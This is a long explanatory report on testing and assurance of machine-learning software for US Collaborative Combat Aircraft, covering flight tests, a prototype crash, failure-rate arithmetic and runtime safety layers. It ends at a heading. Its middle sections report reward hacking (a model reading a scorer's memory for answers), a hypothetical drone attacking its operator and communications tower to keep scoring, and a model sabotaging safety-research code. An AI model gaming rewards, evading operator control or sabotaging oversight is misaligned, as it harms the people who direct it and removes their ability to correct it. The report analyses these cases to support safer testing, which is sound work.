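# Testing and Assurance of Machine-Learning Software for US Collaborative Combat Aircraft

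## What the software does and what flight tests can show

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. The first CCAs are intended mainly for air-to-air combat; strikes, reconnaissance and electronic jamming may follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the service's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate, and cheaper uncrewed jets could restore some of the numbers.

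Five companies won design contracts in January 2024. Three months later the Air Force kept two of them, General Atomics with its YFQ-42A prototype and Anduril with its YFQ-44A. On 17 June 2026 it ordered both aircraft into production, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The contracts cover at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The target price is roughly $30 million each, about a third of the price of an F-35, but the actual price is classified. The long-term goal is about 1,000 aircraft, and *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported a newer plan to have half that number within six years.

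### Two layers of software

Two separate bodies of software fly a CCA. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft in the air and carries out basic commands. Mission autonomy sits above it and turns a person's broad direction into manoeuvres and tactical actions. If a fighter pilot tells a CCA to patrol a stretch of sky, mission autonomy works out the route and when to turn, and flight autonomy moves the control surfaces and sets the engine to follow that route. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* calls mission autonomy the "AI pilot" that governs flight autonomy.

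General Atomics and Anduril each supply the flight autonomy for their own aircraft. The Air Force buys mission autonomy under separate contracts and has not yet chosen a primary supplier. In June 2026 it signed six companies to a six-year arrangement: Anduril, Collins Aerospace, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. It then funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month competitive phases, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that after the first phase the service will assess how close each product is to the standard for initial operational use and keep one or two vendors. It plans to name the primary supplier by summer 2027 and to hold a large fly-off at the three-year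 point in case it wants to switch.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface standard, makes this mixing possible. It fixes the form and meaning of the messages that two pieces of software exchange, so any mission autonomy that follows the standard can pass commands to any aircraft that also follows it. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* quotes an Air Force news release in which Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the service's fighter programmes, said that trials with several partners prove "we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

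That finding shows only compatibility, which does not guarantee good behaviour. Two aircraft can accept the same command to turn hard and still turn at different rates or lose different amounts of speed, so a tactic that works on one may fail on the other. Three funded vendors and two airframes make six possible pairings of software and aircraft. The flights that the Air Force and the companies announced in February 2026 covered three of them, with no vendor's software on both aircraft.

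How much of this software is learning-enabled is not public. Software is learning-enabled if it contains at least one component whose behaviour came from training on data or simulation. The Congressional Research Service wrote of "AI-driven software" and the companies speak of AI pilots, but engineers apply "AI" to hand-written planners and decision rules as readily as to neural networks. In announcing their test flights, the suppliers of the three mission autonomy products identified no trained component and described no training data, but they did not rule out learning. The Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard, but that is a different aircraft running different software. The difficulties with trained networks described below apply to a CCA only if its mission autonomy contains such a network. Many observers think that is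 likely, but nobody can confirm it from the published accounts.

### Why the usual software checks do not carry over to a trained network

Assurance is justified confidence, from tests, analysis and design, that a system will behave acceptably in stated conditions. *Verification* checks whether a product meets its written requirements, such as whether an autopilot holds its altitude within 50 feet. *Validation* checks whether the requirements, and the product built to them, serve the intended purpose. A CCA could meet its altitude requirement and still fail validation because it doesn't help a pilot in combat.

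*Certification* is an authority's formal finding that a product complies with a stated standard. *Airworthiness approval* is a finding of this kind, in which the responsible technical authority accepts that a specific configuration of an aircraft can take off, fly and land safely within stated limits. Approval for a test flight over an empty range can be much narrower than approval for service, and neither covers how good the aircraft's tactics are.

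For ordinary flight software, engineers rely heavily on traceability and coverage. They trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and each line of code back to a requirement, so that the program contains no unexplained functions. Then they run tests until they have exercised every path that matters. For the most critical software on civil airliners, the usual standard, DO-178C, also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a rule reduces the nose-up command when the wing nears its stalling angle, for example, an engineer can point to the line that contains the rule, test it on both sides of the threshold, and explain why the result should hold for untested angles.

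A trained network has no line of code that implements a particular requirement, such as "do not stall". A small network with 20 sensor readings as input, two layers of 256 units each, and four commands as output contains about 72,000 numbers, all set together in training. The program that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a handful of test inputs will execute every line. Full code coverage is therefore easy to reach but nearly worthless as evidence, because the behaviour depends on the numbers, and the same loop would run a good network or a terrible one. No single number represents a requirement either, so engineers cannot trace the requirement to a specific part of the network. Retraining the network to fix one fault can change thousands of the numbers at once, which can alter behaviour that had already passed its tests.

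Requirements are also a problem, because developers often turn to training when nobody can write down the rule they want. An engineer cannot verify software against an aim such as "gain a good position on the opponent" until someone has defined a good position for every relevant speed, height and geometry. Conventional methods still work on the code around the network, and designers can add runtime assurance, a simpler safety layer that overrides commands near a limit. For the learned behaviour itself, much of the evidence has to come from trying the system in many situations and counting what happens, so the assurance case relies heavily on the flight record.

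### The flight record to December 2026

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October. The early flights dealt with airworthiness, flight autonomy and the integration of mission systems, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*.

Tests of mission autonomy followed in February 2026. A YFQ-42A flew with Collins' Sidekick while an operator on the ground sent it commands for more than four hours. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) says the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy" but gives no figure. On 24 February a YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind. Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026) reports Anduril's statement that the aircraft switched to Anduril's own product, Lattice, on the same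 flight and completed the same test points.

Crewed fighters flew beside both prototypes during the summer without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A from the cockpit. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" and the aircraft's software executed them, flying manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. An F-22 pilot had already commanded an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, as a stand-in for a CCA, but the October flight was the first to use a real prototype.

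Each aircraft has also fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A did so in July 2026. According to Anduril, Lattice received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). The missile was inert and the target digital, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Air Force Times, 2026). In November, a YFQ-42A fired from its internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Its target was also digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

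These shots are good evidence about how the aircraft releases a missile and about the data link between operator, aircraft and weapon, but weak evidence about tactical judgement, because a person decided to fire. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force committed to leaving every weapon release to a human operator, though one of its generals also praised the aircraft's ability to carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the person decides whether to fire and the software performs the steps. Turkey and Australia have gone further in one respect by firing missiles from comparable drones at physical target aircraft, both in December 2025.

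All of these events are demonstrations, which show that something can happen. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all attempts, including aborted and unsuccessful ones, and neither the Air Force nor the companies included one in their announcements. The nearest thing to a public count came from an accident.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff near a General Atomics-owned airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. The Air Force paused YFQ-42A flights for about six weeks while it and the company reviewed the accident, but ground testing continued. On 21 May the company announced that flights had resumed. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed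 the software, and "technical authorities" endorsed the change before the aircraft flew again.

The autopilot is part of flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission autonomy that Collins and Shield AI were developing, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted in its report of the accident. The crash is therefore not an example of an AI pilot failing. Neither the company nor the Air Force has blamed machine learning, and nor has any of the press coverage cited here.

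In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said the company's standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours on long-endurance drones that do no heavy manoeuvring. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could make hard turns without overstressing the airframe. "We've only got like 43 flights on that autopilot," Alexander said. "There was an issue with it. We found it, we fixed it."

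Trimble identified the new design as a non-linear inversion autopilot, which helps to explain why weight and balance matter so much. An autopilot of this type carries a mathematical model of the aircraft and runs it backwards, from the motion it wants to the control movement that should produce it. In a simplified version for pitch, the nose accelerates up or down at a rate

a = f + g·d

where d is the deflection of the control surface, g is the effect of each degree of deflection, and f is everything else that tips the nose, including the position of the centre of gravity. To get a desired acceleration a*, the autopilot sets d = (a* − f′)/g′, where f′ and g′ are its own estimates of f and g. If g′ is right and f′ is wrong, the aircraft accelerates at a* + (f − f′). The error in the model turns directly into motion that nobody commanded. Feedback from the sensors normally absorbs small errors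 of this kind, but just after takeoff an aircraft has little height in which to recover from a large one.

This is how such autopilots work in general. General Atomics' statement did not give the chain of events on 6 April or explain why earlier checks had missed the fault. The public explanation is consistent with a failure of either verification or validation. Verification should have caught the error if the autopilot departed from a sound requirement, but the gap was in validation if the requirement itself rested on a wrong assumption about how the aircraft would be loaded.

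The Air Force presented the episode as a success for its approach of taking risks in testing to avoid them in operations. Helfrich called it "failing forward". Less than four weeks after flights resumed, the Air Force ordered the aircraft into production, and Helfrich said that the crash had played no part in the decision. The approach is defensible, since a fault that appears over an empty desert does far less harm than one that appears in war, but it depends on testing long enough for the remaining faults to appear.

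### How much 43 flights can establish

Alexander gave the old autopilot's record in both hours and sorties. Sorties make the closer comparison, with nearly 700,000 flown on the old autopilot and about 43 on the new one. A standard calculation shows how little 43 sorties can establish.

Suppose that each flight has the same probability p of ending in failure, and that flights are independent of one another. The probability of n flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a clean run so long that it would happen no more than 5% of the time if the rate were p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

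n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100, a tester needs 299 flights without a failure. For 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free flights needed is about three times the denominator of the failure rate. If one flight fails, supporting the 1-in-100 claim takes 473 flights in total.

Run the other way, the formula gives the best claim that a fixed number of flights can support. Forty-three clean flights would bound the failure rate only at about 6.7%, or 1 in 15. The YFQ-42A's record was not clean. If its 43 flights include the one loss, the bound is the value of p that solves

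(1 − p)⁴³ + 43p(1 − p)⁴² = 0.05

which is about 10.6%. That is no forecast that one flight in ten will end in a crash. The plain ratio of one loss to 43 flights is 2.3%, and the true rate may be far lower now that the company has corrected the fault. The 10.6% is the highest rate that the count alone cannot exclude at this level of confidence. Even the 1-in-100 standard is loose for a fleet: if 150 aircraft each flew once at that rate, the Air Force would expect to lose one or two of them.

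The figures also cover only the autopilot. They put no bound on failures of mission autonomy, which might make a bad tactical choice even if the aircraft lands intact. The calculation rests on assumptions that do not hold here.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. The formula treats each flight as a separate random trial, but the same code given the same loading and commands will do much the same thing every time. Forty flights with one fuel and weapons load may amount to little more than a single test of that load, and the first flight with a different one may expose a fault almost at once. A mistake about weight and centre of gravity is the kind of fault that could go undetected this way, although General Atomics did not say in its statement whether the aircraft had flown with that loading before.

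The flights would also have to represent the conditions in which the Air Force intends to use the aircraft. So far the CCAs have flown planned tests, mostly over the California desert, and the F-22 pilot directed one of them at a time. War would add jamming, battle damage and an opponent trying to confuse the software, so losses could be more frequent than in testing. But testing may also overstate the loss rate in routine flying, because test teams deliberately look for an aircraft's limits. A count of flights and losses can't show which effect is larger.

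The calculation also depends on the software staying the same. General Atomics changed the autopilot after the crash. Alexander spoke to Trimble after flying had resumed and did not say how many of the 43 flights came before the fix, so the total may cover two versions. On a strict reading, the count restarts at zero with every release. Engineers usually justify keeping some of the earlier evidence by showing exactly what changed and repeating the tests that the change could affect, which is much easier for written code than for a retrained network. The Air Force has built its purchasing plan around mission software that vendors can update quickly, so few versions are likely to go unchanged for 299 flights, let alone 2,995.

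Ordinary service may not fill the gap quickly. The Congressional Research Service noted that officials expect much of the training with CCAs to be virtual and the aircraft to fly less than crewed fighters. Simulation can add many more sorties, because a computer can run thousands for the cost of a few real ones. Before the F-22 flight, Anduril tested control from a crewed fighter with simulated and then real flight hardware, according to D'Urso. However, a bound derived from simulated sorties applies only to the simulated aircraft. If the simulator and the autopilot took their weight and balance figures from the same faulty source, their errors would match and every run would pass.

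## Learned behaviour and the safety limits placed on it

A trained controller learns its behaviour in the simulator, so the simulator's errors matter even more. The best-known air-combat controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. It is not public whether a CCA carries one, so the evidence on how such controllers behave comes from simulation and research aircraft, especially the X-62A.

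### How trial and error produces a controller

Developers start with a simulator that computes how an aircraft and its opponent move. At each time step the program reads the state (speeds, heights, relative positions) and picks an action, such as a stick and throttle setting. The simulator then works out the next state and returns a reward, a number that is higher when the fight is going well. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, give the aim of training as the policy with the highest expected total reward,

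E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

One common algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains two networks together, an "actor", or policy, that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. After a batch of simulated fights, the algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than the critic estimated and less likely otherwise, and it limits how far the policy can change in one update. Training repeats this process over thousands to millions of simulated interactions. The policy learns behaviour such as turning inside the opponent because it brings more reward, without an engineer writing a rule for it.

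A kill may come only after a long series of good choices, so a policy that starts by acting at random rarely earns the main reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for getting behind the opponent. This *reward shaping* speeds up learning, but each added reward could encourage the wrong behaviour.

The AlphaDogfight Trials made the method famous. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a tournament of simulated F-16 gunfights between AI agents from eight teams. The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. The agents received exact data on the opponent's position, which no real sensor provides.

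### When the reward leaves something out

Heron's agent was very good at head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules prohibit because of the risk of collision. The contest allowed these attacks, so the agent had no reason to avoid them. Alignment researchers use the term *reward misspecification* for the general problem of a reward that differs from what its designers wanted.

Adding a penalty for the missing item doesn't necessarily solve the problem. As an invented example, suppose a kill earns 100 points. A cautious policy wins 60% of its fights and breaks off from the rest, so it averages 60 points per fight. A reckless policy wins 90% and collides with its opponent in the other 10%. If a collision loses 100 points, the reckless policy still averages 80, and training will favour it. The cautious policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 300 points, and a designer can't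 know that figure without knowing in advance how often each policy would win and collide.

*Reward hacking* is scoring highly on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) lists it among the limitations that testers of military autonomy should check for explicitly. It remains common in much more capable systems. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a test in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program. The model searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer and returned that.

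Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a military version of this problem at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his thought experiment, a drone earns points for destroying air-defence missiles, but a human operator sometimes forbids a strike. The drone kills the operator for keeping it from earning points. After its designers penalise that, it destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders. The society first reported this as a simulated test, and news outlets around the world did the same. The Air Force denied having run such a simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said that the thought experiment came from outside the military and that the Air Force had never carried it out, though he considered the outcome plausible.

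It is therefore not evidence about any real system, but it is a sound illustration of a badly written reward if two further conditions hold. The drone must earn the points whether or not the operator approves the strike, and its training must have included attacks on the operator or the tower, or something similar enough for the policy to generalise from. A designer can remove the first condition by giving no points for an unauthorised strike. A weapon that physically can't fire without a human command adds a barrier that doesn't depend on the reward.

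### Leaving the simulator

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme flew learned controllers on the X-62A. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes how teams ran their agents first in a purely software simulation, then with real flight hardware in the loop, and only then on the aircraft. The agents controlled stick, rudder and throttle, and the jet's ordinary flight control system turned those inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Flights began in December 2022. 50skyshades' *VISTA X-62 advancing autonomy and changing the face of air power* reports more than 17 hours of flying by an AI agent. DARPA acknowledged some differences from the simulated results but reported no major problems.

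In April 2024 DARPA announced that the programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The engagements began with defensive set-ups and built up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The AI may still have broken training rules, because a safety pilot could let a minor breach pass without taking over. In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

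These flights tested the agents against real aerodynamics but gave them unrealistically clear data about the fight. Search, an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A's agent received the opponent's data directly, in perhaps fewer than 100 parameters, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second. Real sensors are also less reliable. Radar warning receivers report threats that aren't there, and infrared cameras lose a target that has too little contrast with the sky. If an enemy jams GPS, the aircraft's own navigation can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. A network trained only on exact positions has no training on a target that disappears for two seconds, so nobody can assume that it will respond sensibly. This difference between the conditions in training and those in use is called *distribution shift*.

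Tests in 2026 have begun to close the gap. In February, Lockheed Martin flew an agent trained in simulation through missile-evasion tests on the X-62A, according to Stickney, in *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. In April, the HAVE HEAT programme gave an AI agent on the same aircraft live data from an infrared search-and-track pod. The agent flew 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The HAVE HEAT tests directly address one of Search's objections, but they don't cover jamming or an enemy trying to deceive the sensor. The number of attempts is again not reported.

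DARPA and the Air Force have also moved from a single special aircraft to standard F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit under a programme called VENOM. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. A related programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use these jets to test several agents at once, and Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* gives 12 to 24 months for expanding to several aircraft. The new target is combat beyond visual range. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At longer range an aircraft depends almost entirely on sensors and data links, so faults in the simulated sensors matter more. DARPA's outgoing programme manager,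 Brigadier General James Valpiani, conceded that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

### Retraining and the value of old tests

By DARPA's count, the ACE teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This is an impressive pace of development, but it makes the flights harder to use as test evidence because no single version of the software was flown much.

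Testers can't rely on a new version of a trained network just because it scores as well as the old one on the same tests. Ellis and colleagues describe an agent whose programmer believes it has learned to reach a goal square on a grid. The goal square was green in every training run, and the agent has in fact learned to go to green squares. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong aim. It differs from reward misspecification because it can occur even when the reward is correct, if training never separates the intended aim from the learned one.

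If every enemy in a combat simulator flies faster than every friendly aircraft, one network might learn to attack enemies and another to attack whatever is fast. Both would get the same score in that simulator. Retraining could replace the first network with the second, and rerunning all the old tests would show no change. Only a test with a slow enemy and a fast friendly aircraft would reveal the difference, and testers would have to think of including one.

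Training can also affect behaviour outside the task being trained. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on programming tasks on which it could cheat. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, including by sabotaging code for safety research. A flight controller is a much smaller and narrower network, so the result may not carry over, but it is still a reason to retest more than the behaviour the retraining was meant to change.

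Engineers can avoid part of this problem by putting the most important limits outside the network. Test results for a separate safety layer still apply when the network changes, as long as the layer's guarantee doesn't depend on how the network behaves.

### Runtime assurance and the Guardrails system

Runtime assurance is a layer of this kind, and F-16s already carry a crude form. Their automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicts when the jet is about to hit the ground, takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. A complete takeover is acceptable in an emergency, but it is a nuisance for an aircraft that must manoeuvre hard near its limits for minutes at a time.

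Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Guardrails takes control gradually and needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a set of limits and a backup manoeuvre. In these tests, the backup was a 180-degree turn at constant height, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

Checking the current height against the limit wouldn't be enough. An aircraft 300 feet above a floor, in a 30-degree dive at 600 feet per second, will reach it in one second, when it may already be too late to pull out. Guardrails therefore asks a different question many times over: if the backup manoeuvre began now, would the aircraft stay inside its limits? The software simulates the manoeuvre over the next T seconds and computes a margin

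h = min{ smallest distance from any limit along the predicted path, margin by which the manoeuvre ends in a known safe condition }

If h is positive, a safe way out still exists. The system then blends two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_desired + λu_backup, with λ = exp(−β max{0, h})

Here u_desired comes from the pilot or AI, u_backup comes from the backup manoeuvre, and the constant β sets how close to the limit the system begins to act. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the desired command passes through almost unchanged. At the edge of the safe region, λ equals 1 and the backup has full control.

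As an illustration, suppose that the pilot asks for 4 g and the backup calls for 1.2 g, roughly what a level turn at 34 degrees of bank requires. The command that reaches the aircraft depends on βh:

| βh | λ | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.86 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.97 g |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.47 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.20 g |

The safety proof follows from the last row. The aircraft can leave the safe region only by crossing its edge, and at the edge it is flying the backup manoeuvre, which by construction keeps it inside. The proof assumes little about where u_desired comes from, which makes the method attractive for neural networks. It does require the desired command to vary smoothly enough with the aircraft's state, so a network that jumps between a few fixed manoeuvres would not qualify.

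### The September 2024 flights

Singletary and colleagues worked with the Air Force Test Pilot School on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew 14 test points, including deliberate attempts to break the limits, and Guardrails completed all 14.

In the altitude test, the system had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed within those limits. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit. In another test, the pilot flew towards a *geofence*, an invisible boundary on the map, and kept rolling towards it for about 25 seconds. Guardrails cancelled most of the roll and held the jet parallel to the boundary. The longest test combined the geofence with limits on altitude and load factor,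 and the pilot repeatedly tried to breach them for ten minutes.

The load-factor limits worked less well. The system restricted commands to between 0.2 and 4 g, without blending. The measured load still went over the limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple lag in the model. The excess did no harm, and adding a margin, as the researchers suggest, would probably prevent it. But it shows that a guarantee that held for the model failed for the aircraft. The model also treated the jet as a point mass, left out wind and assumed that the nose always points along the flight path.

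The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the floor, and the system intervened earlier than it needed to. Guardrails had no rule against rapid losses of speed, which occurred in some tests and would make an aircraft an easy target in a dogfight.

Fourteen successes are a small sample, and by the arithmetic used for the YFQ-42A's flights they would only put an upper bound of about 19% on the failure rate. The proof and the pilot's hostile flying make the case stronger than the count alone would. But Singletary also runs a company that develops this technology commercially, so independent repetition would be valuable.

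The biggest gap is that Guardrails supervised a person rather than a neural network. A hostile pilot is a demanding test, but a neural network can expose different weaknesses, for example by changing commands more rapidly than a person would. The flights also didn't include avoiding other aircraft, which matters a great deal for a jet meant to fly beside crewed fighters. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) combines collision avoidance with geofencing, but only in simulation, and its guarantee doesn't formally account for limits on how hard the aircraft can turn or accelerate.

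The Air Force moved closer to the missing test in April 2026, when the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme installed a third-party autonomous agent on the X-62A and tried out safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within what the Air Force calls "user-established operational limits". Ryan gives no figures for how often the rules took effect and does not say whether they ever failed.

Even a perfect layer of this type would cover only the limits that someone can write as a formula. A floor of 18,700 feet does not stop an aircraft from flying into an ambush at 20,000 feet or mistaking a friendly jet for an enemy. Developers turn to machine learning for these judgements, which have no simple distance h to a boundary.

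### What the safety layer itself depends on

A safety layer can also fail when its own software works as designed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examined this for Have Leash, a planned experiment that was still hypothetical at the time. A neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, and a runtime assurance layer would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence.

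The method starts from unacceptable losses, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and works back through the hazards that could cause them. The analyst then examines the signals that pass between people, software and aircraft, and asks what would happen if each one came when it shouldn't, didn't come, came too early or late, or lasted too long or ended too soon. This identifies ways an accident could happen without any part breaking.

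The collision-avoidance layer needs the lead aircraft's position report to calculate a safe distance. If the report is wrong or late, the layer can keep the wingman a safe distance from the wrong position. A jet at 500 knots moves about 840 feet in a second. Hobbs and colleagues therefore required both aircraft to check the data for plausible values, and the wingman to follow a contingency plan when its uncertainty grew too large. The network may well use the same report, so one bad signal can cause errors in both the network and the collision-avoidance layer that supervises it.

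The analysis also identified "soft" constraints that the layer wouldn't enforce, such as keeping the lead aircraft in sight and staying out of its jet wash. A brief violation may be harmless, but the risk grows the longer it lasts. The designers could discourage violations through the reward in training, and the safety pilot would decide when to intervene. The requirements included telling the pilot plainly that the layer doesn't protect against these violations.

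In the analysis, that pilot takes control if the assurance layer reports a fault or if a separate monitor detects that the aircraft has left its test envelope. A CCA has nobody aboard, so each of these handovers would need an automatic replacement or a data link to someone elsewhere. Either would introduce new failures that also need to be analysed.

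## How far pilots should rely on the aircraft

A CCA has nobody aboard to take over when something goes wrong, so the decision to step in may fall to a pilot in another jet, who is also flying and fighting. That pilot has to judge when the software is likely to be right. *Trust calibration* means matching a person's reliance on a system to its actual reliability in the situation at hand. A pilot who relies on the software too much fails to step in when it is making a mistake, while one who relies on it too little supervises every turn and overrides good decisions, so the aircraft adds work instead of removing it.

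Even an accurate average success rate can lead pilots to rely on the aircraft too much or too little. Suppose that a CCA's software succeeds in 95% of familiar engagements and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and that 80% of the engagements in peacetime exercises are familiar. Its average success rate in those exercises is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. A pilot who knows only that figure underrates the software by 7 percentage points in a familiar engagement and overrates it by 28 in an unfamiliar one.

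Suppose also that the pilot could take over, by sending detailed orders, and would then succeed 75% of the time in either kind of engagement. Since 88 is more than 75, the pilot never does. That costs little in peacetime, but war might make 70% of engagements unfamiliar:

| What the pilot does | Success in exercises | Success in war |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything to the software | 88% | 70.5% |
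| Always takes over | 75% | 75% |
| Takes over only in unfamiliar engagements | 91% | 81% |

In war, a pilot who trusts the software based on its average performance does worse than one who doesn't trust it at all. The best policy depends on the pilot recognising when an engagement is unfamiliar to the software. This is difficult because a fight that looks routine from the cockpit may differ from the training data in a way the pilot can't see.

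### What the pilot decides

A fighter pilot directing a CCA chooses the task and leaves the manoeuvres to mission autonomy. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) compares the pilot to a "quarterback". The U.S. Air Force is stricter about weapons and reserves every release for a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft at all times.

The rule does not settle how specific the decision must be. A pilot who approves one shot at one identified aircraft seconds before launch has chosen the target. But if the pilot approves attacks on anything that matches a description, inside a set area, for the next ten minutes, the software does much of the target selection. The Air Force's phrase "within pilot-defined parameters" could describe either arrangement. In its announcement, the Air Force doesn't give a time limit for an authorisation or say whether the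 aircraft needs new approval when a friendly jet flies into the area.

Pilots may also have too little time for each decision. The Air Force has not settled how many CCAs one pilot will direct, but past proposals have ranged from three to eight (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). If every aircraft in the group needed a firing decision in the same 30 seconds, a pilot with three would have ten seconds for each, and a pilot with eight would have less than four. The pilot would also have to fly their own jet during that time.

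Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said on 1 December 2026 that mental workload was already overwhelming operators in general. Cropsey wants the decision about what to shoot to be largely intuitive, with an interface as simple as a phone's. A simple display would save time, but it could remove the information a pilot needs to catch a mistake. If the screen shows only "hostile, 92%", the pilot can approve the shot quickly but is mostly approving the software's conclusion.

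*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) attributes a series of friendly-fire incidents involving the ground-based Patriot air-defence system to excess trust in the system. Patriot had human operators in the loop, but this trust made it a fully autonomous weapon in practice. Analysts of such incidents also blamed poor training, too little understanding of the system and too little time to think. The paper concludes that meaningful control of a CCA requires an operator who understands how its targeting works, knows enough about the situation and can question the machine's choice.

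Human authorisation still has value when those conditions are only partly met. A pilot may have information that the software lacks, such as that a friendly aircraft is off course or that commanders have just changed the rules of engagement. Requiring authorisation also stops a CCA from starting an attack on its own if jamming cuts its data link. But a CCA that can't get permission to fire is less useful in combat, so commanders who expect jamming would have a reason to favour broad authorisations given in advance, which are the hardest kind to make well.

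### Reported trust and observed reliance

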